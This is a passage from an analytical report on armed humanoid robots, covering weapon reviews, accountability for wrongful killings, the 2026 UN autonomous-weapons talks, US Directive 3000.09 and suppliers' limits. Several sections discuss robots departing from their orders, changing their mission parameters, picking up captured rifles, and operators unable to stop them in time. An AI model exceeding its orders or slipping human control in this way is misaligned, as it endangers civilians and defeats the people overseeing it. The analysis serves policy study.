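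An army could separately review every combination of weapon type and major software update. Six types of weapon and four updates a year would require 24 reviews, each with its own trials. Approving only two types and locking the rest would reduce the work, but the locks would not prevent the use of captured weapons.

Reviewers must consider captured weapons only if they should expect the robot to use them. A depot robot may never come near a loose rifle. But if a robot enters firefights and tests have shown that it can pick up a rifle, reviewers could hardly call it unexpected when it does. They would be sensible to review such a humanoid as a weapon even when the army sends it in unarmed. Testers should also leave rifles and knives in its path to see what it does with them.

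Updates create a second problem. The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again when a modification alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. An engineer can usually show that a new battery leaves a conventional gun's aiming unchanged, but with a system like Figure's Helix, retraining the robot to climb stairs might also change whom it identifies as a fighter. The army should assume that such an update affects targeting until tests suggest otherwise.

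A general-purpose model's behaviour can also change without an update. In the AI tests described earlier, small changes in wording altered how readily models obeyed a stop order or favoured a war. The robot's standing instructions are therefore part of the weapon, and an officer who rewrites them may alter the weapon as much as a programmer would. Reviewers could approve a fixed set of standing instructions and require the robot to reject any others. Mission orders would still vary, so reviewers would also have to test a wide range of them.

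Engineers can make reviews easier by keeping target recognition in a separate model that they don't change when they improve the robot's walking. They should also prevent the robot from learning during a mission. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful, if machine learning can change how it functions after activation.

Outsiders may learn little about how states review their weapons. In 2013 Article 36 pointed out that Britain did not publish its reviews. The ICRC considers reviews essential but thinks they cannot replace international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

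### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Suppose the robot shoots a man on the landing who has raised his hands. The model's developer knew that the model sometimes mistook raised hands for a shooting stance in dim light, and mentioned this in a long technical document. The manufacturer told the army that the robot could recognise surrender. The commander believed this, and the operator approved the shot after a second and a half because the screen showed "armed".

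| Who | What they controlled | When they would deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Where the robot went and when it could fire | They ignored known limits or sent it among residents without good reason |
| Operator | Approval of the shot and the stop button | They approved carelessly although they had time and a clear picture |
| Robot maker | Sensors, locks, stopping time and instructions for users | It concealed a defect or promised an ability that the robot lacked |
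| Model developer | How the planner interpreted the scene | It failed to test for an obvious danger or to give a clear warning |

Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, asks which of these people should be punished, since nobody can imprison a machine. Acheson wrote the submission for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which opposes all military use of AI.

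In this example the maker seems most to blame, because it made a false promise about something that could get a person killed. Convicting anybody would still be difficult. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain, whereas some forms of civil liability require only a simpler causal connection. The man's family might therefore be more likely to receive compensation than to see someone go to prison. The state that sent the robot would also be responsible under international law, but a payment from its treasury might not make any of the four more careful.

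A soldier who shoots a civilian after an honest and reasonable mistake may not have committed a crime, so a killing can already end without a conviction when no robot is involved. The new danger is that a robot may do something that would be reckless in a soldier, although none of the people behind it was reckless enough to convict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this could happen. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

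An army could close much of this gap before the mission. It could require the developer and maker to list known failures in plain language, and a named officer to read the list and accept responsibility for using the robot in that building. An investigator could then trace the killing to the officer's decision if the officer ignored the list, or to the company if the list was false.

An army that gives an operator two seconds and a misleading label has controlled most of the decision to fire. The operator is still the easiest person to blame, because their approval is the last human act before the shot. Holding only the operator accountable would be as unfair as Hawley considers the reprimand proposed for the Patriot officer.

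### Would a robot show more restraint?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist and the author of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. One of his reasons is that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself. Another is that it does not feel fear or want revenge for a dead friend.

A simple calculation shows how much the first point could matter. Suppose a soldier who holds fire against a gunman has a 50 per cent chance of dying, and that he counts a civilian's life as equal to his own. If p is the chance that the person behind the door is a gunman, shooting saves more of the lives he is counting only when:

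0.5 × p > 1 − p

He should therefore be more than 67 per cent sure. If losing a robot matters only a hundredth as much as losing a soldier, the left-hand side becomes 0.005 × p, and the robot should be more than 99.5 per cent sure. The law does not set such percentages, and the ICRC denies that anyone can reduce these judgements to numbers. Still, the comparison shows why an army could order a robot to take far fewer chances with civilians' lives than a soldier.

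If a soldier stands directly behind the robot and faces the same danger, the threshold falls back to 67 per cent. A strict threshold would also help little if the robot wrongly calculated its certainty as 99.5 per cent.

Arkin's point is a better argument for building robots that wait before shooting than for making them autonomous. A robot that can wait before shooting can usually also wait for a person's decision, and it can retreat if it loses its communications link. Software that blocks an operator's doubtful shots would keep much of the benefit without letting the robot kill on its own.

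Waiting would also help a robot deal with surrender, because it could see whether a man who bends down with a rifle lets go of it. But this only helps if the robot can interpret what it sees. The ICRC describes wounded fighters who gesture incoherently in pain or move towards enemy lines to get medical help, and a robot might take that movement for an attack. The ICRC warns that using machines that cannot recognise such people, especially in large numbers, may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors. The three Russians who surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot in January show that soldiers will try to give themselves up to a machine, but not that software alone can recognise the attempt.

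Acheson's reply to the argument about emotions is that a machine without fear or anger also has no mercy and would not question a commander's order. Both sides have evidence, since some soldiers have murdered prisoners and others have refused to. Designers could partly imitate that refusal by letting a robot decline an order to shoot but never an order to stop. The robot would still have to recognise that an order to shoot was wrong, and a commander planning a massacre would probably have the safeguard removed.

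The objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity would remain even if robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The Holy See has argued that it is wrong to let any machine, however advanced, control whether a person lives or dies. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* says that the loss of human dignity, agency and moral responsibility is also central to humanitarian organisations' case against these weapons. On this view, a machine should not kill someone because sensor readings matched a stored profile, without any person having considered that the target was a human being.

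A defender of robots could answer that an artillery crew doesn't consider its victims individually either, and that a civilian would rather survive than be killed by a thoughtful soldier. If autonomous robots did kill far fewer civilians, it would be hard to tell the families of civilians killed by soldiers that dignity was worth the extra deaths. But nobody has shown that they would, and a humanoid that waits for approval could save many of the same lives. Approval answers the dignity objection only if the operator looks at the man on the landing and decides whether he should die, instead of accepting the label on the screen.

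## The United Nations negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically requires an army to have a human look at a person before a humanoid robot shoots them. States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

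### Why one state can stop the others

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol, including any new one, binds only the states that accept it.

A government that opposes a rule can also prevent the others from adopting one. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. Mandates and expert reports also need consensus, so an objector can stop a rule years before there would be a text to sign.

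The argument for consensus is that rules on a weapon achieve little without the states that build it. Singapore made this point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-made transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The argument applies strongly to humanoids, because Foundation is based in the United States and most of the world's humanoids come from China. But consensus also gives the most reluctant states the most influence over the wording. Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs just to reach agreement, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

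### From the first talks to the 2026 deadline

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to hold the first talks, and in 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, which will be harder to avoid when the weapon is a humanoid robot.

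In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN, 2025). States could later turn these elements into a treaty or a political declaration.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a first resolution on these weapons in 2023 (UN, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The 2024 vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, and led to talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, and the full Assembly then voted 164 to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous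 weapons systems*, 2025). The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

In October 2026 a First Committee resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument won the support of 163 states, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News. Support has hardly grown since 2024, but it was already close to the maximum of 193 UN members. The resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

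### The text of September 2026

The GGE met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In the version he presented on 3 September 2026, he removed a paragraph that had used the word "shall". Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted losing the paragraph because it had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

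The next afternoon he suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps the last day of a meeting from ending. The group adopted its report by consensus that night.

In den Bosch summarised the elements for the following week's preparatory meeting. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is and affirm that international humanitarian law applies to it. They require "control and human judgment" so that its use complies with the law. They also include measures to reduce risks during the weapon's life and to preserve responsibility and accountability.

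The phrase "control and human judgment" replaced "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the United States had opposed the longer phrase in 2025, arguing that the term was new, that international humanitarian law did not require it and that states interpreted such terms differently. Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

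The elements include both of the words governments had been arguing over, "control" and "judgement", but let armies apply them in very different ways. Italy said that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control. An army could probably claim to meet the requirement by having a person approve each shot, or by having a person only set the robot's area and time limit before it enters a building.

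Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to use the resulting text as the basis for negotiations, as did Brazil, Mexico and other supporters of a treaty. The United States was happier with the text and praised the definition and the paragraphs on control as major advances.

### What governments want, and why

By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had said the same in a joint statement (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Austria argues that a treaty is needed because each country will otherwise interpret the existing law in its own way, and because more discussion will not settle the remaining disputes. Brazil adds that the matter is urgent. The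 ICRC also wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It says that IHL already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Israel also argued in earlier sessions that existing law is sufficient and that such weapons may have humanitarian benefits.

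The American position is less categorical. In September the United States said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed a mandate of several years, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

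These governments are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to a humanoid's shots as they do to a soldier's. But the law does not specify how an army should set up the robot, its communications link and its operator to comply with these rules, and states disagree even about when an attack begins. If each state chooses its own form of human control, as Russia prefers, and one state decides that a spoken order to clear the second floor is enough, the existing legal requirement for control gives the building's residents little protection.

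China's position is harder to place. In September it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention and asked for a new mandate acceptable to everyone. In a working paper of 2022, it had divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable ones five features:

- enough lethal force to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
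- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- the ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expected

China's paper comes closer than the other positions to judging weapons by whether people could lose control of them. The last feature it lists would fit a general-purpose robot that taught itself new tasks in the field. The paper also says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. A humanoid in a deep tunnel would fail this requirement as soon as its communications link broke.

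However, hardly any weapon will count as unacceptable if it must have all five features. Few armies would want a robot that nobody could switch off and that shot at everyone, including its own side. A humanoid that kills the man on the landing because the stop command takes 3.5 seconds would not qualify, since it has an off switch and distinguishes between targets, though badly. China could support a ban on unacceptable weapons defined this way and still field every armed humanoid that its military writers have described.

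### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Russian objections over procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the final talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties never carried out the formal review of the convention and its protocols.

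States agreed on a mandate for the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) covering 2027 and 2028. According to A News, the group will develop an instrument on how to apply and implement international humanitarian law in relation to autonomous weapons, and other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. Adopting a protocol would again require consensus, so the states that prevented a negotiating mandate in November could object again.

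Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the parties had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, and the ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding one. The new mandate still goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Its subject, the application of existing law, is close to what the United States had asked for in September. Supporters of a treaty got an instrument to work on, but not the commitment to new prohibitions that many of them wanted.

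Press accounts differ on which countries prevented a stronger outcome. Khaama Press and The News International name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, says that Russia actively drew out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules, but does not mention Israel. The case against Israel therefore rests on fewer reports, and there was no vote that could settle the matter. None of the accounts lists China among the opponents, though China's call for a mandate acceptable to everyone would have let it avoid taking sides.

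Estimates of how many states supported binding rules in November range from more than 95 to more than 100. These states could negotiate through the General Assembly instead, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. States have negotiated outside the CCW before, agreeing on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the CCW's parties had failed to do so. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the work elsewhere. A separate treaty would probably come sooner and contain stricter rules, but it would bind only the states that joined, and most of the states whose armies are testing humanoids might not join.

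### What the elements do about loss of control

The September elements are the closest to an agreed international text on autonomous weapons, so they show how much states can currently accept. They were drafted to ensure compliance with international humanitarian law, which overlaps only partly with preventing the four kinds of lost control.

The wording "control and human judgment" requires a human role but does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act, which matters when an operator cannot intervene in time. The chair's summary mentions no duty to build in a way of stopping the weapon, and Panama regretted that the text lacked guidance on exercising control in practice. Indirect control may include limits set in advance, which keep working without a communications link. The GGE had already told states in its 2023 report to limit, when necessary, a weapon's types of target and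 the duration, area and scale of its operation. On the landing, such limits would restrict where and for how long the robot could shoot, but they would not require anyone to be able to call off the shot.

Predictability matters most for an AI that departs from its orders. Brazil said that the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which all earlier drafts had contained, and that it failed to recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. But *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January consultation had already noticed missing language on the three terms. Armenia still welcomed safeguards on reliability on 3 September, so at least some of this wording seems to have disappeared in the last two days.

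The elements require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The chair had weakened this wording on 3 September, explaining that understanding was difficult to ensure and that the text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A manufacturer might satisfy this with a long technical document that no officer reads. For a humanoid with a general-purpose model, even that document would be hard to write honestly, because nobody can list in advance what the robot might do in an unfamiliar building. If reviewers took the requirement seriously, it could keep such a robot out of inhabited buildings, but a reliability requirement would have given them a clearer reason to ask for thousands of trials, which most armies would prefer not to run.

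The group came close to a rule on machines that change their own missions. On the last afternoon, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters among the elements still missing, so the group probably dropped or weakened the paragraph the night after Türkiye spoke. Such a rule would have applied to a humanoid that finds a staircase blocked and goes through a flat that its orders put off limits. Türkiye's exception for self-protection could also allow a robot with a rifle to return fire.

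The clearest agreed wording on hacking is still in the 2019 principles, under which states should consider physical security and safeguards against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or acquire these weapons. This covers false commands and poisoned sensor data, but it does not require states to adopt any safeguards. The chair's summary of the 2026 elements mentions only risk mitigation in general, which may include security. Armenia had asked for the text to cover the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons, and regretted on 3 September that it did not. Diversion matters for humanoids because an enemy can carry away one with a flat battery and reprogram it.

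The text hardly addresses escalation. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution lists miscalculation and escalation as concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), but the elements in the text regulate how a state attacks. If robot patrols from North and South fired at each other with perfect accuracy and hit only lawful targets, both armies might be complying with IHL, yet the exchange could still start a war. Keeping robots away from disputed borders, or ordering them to hold fire there, would need a different kind of agreement, possibly one between the two neighbours alone.

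### Which humanoids count

These rules apply only to a "lethal autonomous weapon system". The chair's June draft described this as one or more weapons combined with components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in, as quoted by Sari (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target without a person the core of the definition. Delegations had argued over the word "identify" in 2025. The word matters because if a weapon must perform every listed function by itself, a manufacturer can keep it outside the definition by assigning one of those functions to a person.

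The chair recorded the group's understanding of the definition on 4 September, just before the final talks. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on its main function or the purpose its designers had in mind, although some delegations had proposed tests of that kind.

A remotely operated humanoid falls outside the definition if the operator chooses every target and fires every shot, and the robot's software could do neither. If the software could do both and the army has only switched that function off, the chair's explanation suggests that the robot falls within the definition. By the same reasoning, a robot that asks for approval before firing would fall outside the definition if a lock physically prevented it from firing without approval, but probably not if a technician could change the approval setting. This approach is sensible because an army could change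 such a setting in the middle of a battle, but an inspector would have to examine the software to apply it, and Türkiye has already said that the text must not require states to share source code.

Whether the definition covers a robot also depends on the order it is given. The text distinguishes a category of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out an attack have identified, such as a particular formation. An officer who lets a robot shoot every armed person in a tunnel has given it a category, so the definition covers the robot. An officer who has watched four gunmen enter the tunnel and sends the robot after them has arguably identified a specific group, so the definition may not cover the robot. The robot would still have to recognise the four men in the dark, perhaps among other people, and could shoot the wrong person.

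The definition requires at least one weapon, so it does not cover an unarmed supply humanoid. If the robot picked up a rifle, whether it was covered could depend on word order. The December 2025 draft, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the weapon and the components to form a "functionally integrated combination", which poorly describes a robot and a rifle it found. The June draft applied "functionally integrated" only to the components, so it would cover that pair more easily. The chair's emphasis on capability also supports covering it, because a robot built to carry crates would count once it held a rifle and could choose whom to shoot.

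The CCW applies only to armed conflict, so it would not cover a humanoid guarding a border in peacetime, even one that was armed and fully autonomous. Foundation has discussed this job with the US government.

A humanoid that became autonomous through an update would meet the definition once it could select and engage targets, whatever its designers intended. It is difficult, however, to ensure that anyone checks for this change. The elements call for legal reviews of weapons, but France and the United States both said that the review of modified systems still needed work. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also insists that each state review weapons only according to its own obligations. An army could buy a remotely operated humanoid, review it, and a year later install software that lets it choose its own targets, without any agreed international text on when the robot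 must be reviewed again.

A robot that runs on a general-purpose model may not even need an update. A model that can follow the order "carry these crates upstairs" might also be able to follow "shoot anyone who comes upstairs" if the robot were given a rifle, even though its makers never trained it to shoot people. An army that had never tested for this ability could honestly classify the robot as unable to select and attack people.

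## National rules, voluntary declarations and suppliers' limits

Until states agree on international rules, each government decides whether anyone has to check what its army's robots could do with a rifle. The United States has published detailed rules for such checks in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012 and published a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2023.

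### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, although many people think it does and TIME's description of Pentagon protocols encourages this misreading. The directive also sets out an approval procedure for autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every shot. An officer could arguably satisfy the wording by choosing the building, the hour and the rules for firing before the robot goes in. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the first version.

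The main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Whether a humanoid needs this review depends on how the army intends to use it.

| Intended use of the humanoid | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| It carries crates, unarmed | No, because the directive does not apply |
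| It fires only at people an operator has selected, and has no other mode | No, because it counts as semi-autonomous |
| It shoots down drones that attack an uncrewed supply vehicle, while an operator supervises | No, because it attacks objects to defend a deployed vehicle |
| It usually waits for an operator to select a target, but has a mode for choosing its own | Yes |
| It clears a floor and shoots anyone it judges to be armed | Yes |

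The chair of the UN talks based his definition on what a weapon can do, whereas the American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the weapon is meant to be used. A humanoid whose general-purpose model could choose targets might therefore be exempt from senior review if the army did not intend to use it that way. Commanders would need approval to use the robot autonomously later, or to modify it so that it acts autonomously. But they could break this rule without noticing, for example by rewriting a standing instruction that unexpectedly affects whom the robot shoots.

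The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Developers have to reduce the risk of such engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the directive distinguishes from eliminating the risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but the directive gives no figure for acceptable risk and leaves one official to oversee work on minimum thresholds. Without a figure, testers cannot know whether they need a few hundred failure-free trials or tens of thousands.

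Several of the directive's requirements would help with an AI that exceeds its orders. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator, so a robot that lost its link on the stairs would not be allowed to carry on shooting in the next house. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also require "explicit, well-defined uses" for AI, a description that fits carrying crates on a known route but hardly fits clearing buildings.

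The directive requires cybersecurity and protection from tampering to prevent hijacking. It does less about operators who react too slowly. They must have clear procedures for switching functions off, but the directive does not specify how quickly they must be able to do this, and senior officials may approve autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. The directive also does not address two armies' machines reacting to each other.

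Only the Pentagon enforces the directive, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review when military need is urgent. Congress requires the department to report such waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA or govern border control. It therefore would not apply if Foundation's humanoids patrolled the southern border for the Department of Homeland Security.

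### The memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The public text, issued under the Defense Department's secondary name (Department of War, 2026), does not support this reading. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement, and leaving a directive out of a strategy does not repeal it. The strategy also has a classified annex, which might go further. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) still named the directive as American policy in March, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, described the directive's reviews as still in force.

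Other parts of the memo give Human Rights Watch better grounds for concern. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, seemingly including those in the directive. He also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo.

He also wants the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This order covers the whole department and does not single out weapons. If it were applied to humanoids, a test site running ten trials a day could finish only 300 in those 30 days, far too few to show that serious failures are rare. Under the directive, the army would still have to test the new model, and would need another senior review if the model differed substantially from the approved one.

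On 5 June, President Trump then signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update and warned that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its 3 September deadline.

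The updated directive may allow more autonomy. In April the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its guide to choosing targets. According to NDTV, the revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The guide also says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but this describes current practice and does not limit what a new directive could permit.

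### Attempts to write the rule into law

The Pentagon can change its own directive but could not waive a statute in the same way. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence act that would write the human-judgement rule and the review process into law. Weapons would need operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could reveal a shared fault after reports from only a few units.

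The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon. But it asks for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or influences plans for using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines could help limit escalation by covering AI advisers at headquarters, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover because they are not weapons.

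The Senate draft largely endorses the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons and would not stop it. Tsotniashvili, an expert who spoke to Small Wars Journal (2026), considers the provision a step forward but warns that without ways to hold people accountable, it may preserve only the appearance of human control.

Congress still seemed to be working on the act in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the Senate provisions fail this year, they may well return. They largely follow a bill by Jack Reed and another senator, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

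A law would also need people to carry out the tests. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. The smaller office would have more weapons to test. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous systems for firing, breaching and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028.

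### Other governments and the Political Declaration

In 2021 France's defence ethics committee rejected lethal weapons that can change their own rules for attacking targets and act without any assessment by military command. It accepted more limited autonomy under conditions. The rejection directly addresses the problem of an AI that departs from its orders, but the committee only advises the defence minister, who would have to enforce any ban. The American directive forbids no category of autonomous weapon outright.

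In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and be thoroughly tested, and that people should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. The declaration therefore covers cases where a human override fails or an AI departs from its orders. It gives little detail on how fast an off switch must work, so a switch that took 3.5 seconds to stop a humanoid could comply.

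The declaration is not legally binding, and no inspector or court enforces it. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it. It could still be useful, because a government that has promised an off switch may find it awkward to buy a robot without one.

Support has weakened for the declarations issued at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including the United States and China, backed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final declaration. The United States and China, whose plans for military humanoids are the best documented, did not sign.

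### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can also refuse to let armies use their models for certain purposes. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks but would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. The limit on weapons mainly addresses the danger of an AI departing from its orders, because it would prevent an unreliable model from making that decision.

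In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to remove its limits, and on 27 February Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the new terms, according to Human Rights Watch.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier; neither court decided whether a person must approve a robot's shots. In June NDTV still described Anthropic as a supplier to the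 classified networks.

The June presidential memorandum put more pressure on suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system soldiers depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate its policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not mention such limits explicitly, but a company whose model refuses to select targets does prevent one use of it.

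The government has good reason not to want suppliers to be able to shut the robots down. Ukraine lost expensive drones when SpaceX restricted its Starlink accounts, and a supplier that could stop a fleet of humanoids could do so in the middle of a battle. An attacker who broke into the supplier might do the same. But if the supplier found that an update made its robots mistake work jackets for uniforms, it would have to wait for official approval before stopping them.

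### What other AI companies allow

OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon still contains limits. According to its announcement, the models run only in the cloud, and the contract forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. The cloud-only limit would rule out a humanoid that had to keep fighting without a network connection. The limit on autonomous weapons may add little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of each shot and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

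Google, whose planner can control humanoids, removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its principles in February 2025.

A supplier can enforce its terms most easily when the model runs on the supplier's servers, where it can look for misuse and cut off access. If an army copies the model onto a robot, the supplier may have only its contract, and it may never learn how the army used the model. An enemy that downloads a freely available model is unlikely to follow its licence.

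Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions affect the outcome more as systems become more autonomous. This is a reason to let developers warn about and refuse uses they consider unsafe, but a weaker reason to let them set national policy, because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive.

### Robot makers' promises

In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible. Figure has said it will not put its humanoids into military roles, although the head of Scout AI sits on its board. Foundation is pursuing military roles for its humanoids.

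These promises could keep some capable robots out of firefights, though they do not make an armed robot easier to control. Courts and governments cannot readily enforce the promises, so enforcement depends on customers, employees and bad publicity. A maker also has little control over a robot after selling it. In 2024 Chinese soldiers held an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that resembled a Unitree model, and the company said it did not sell to the army.

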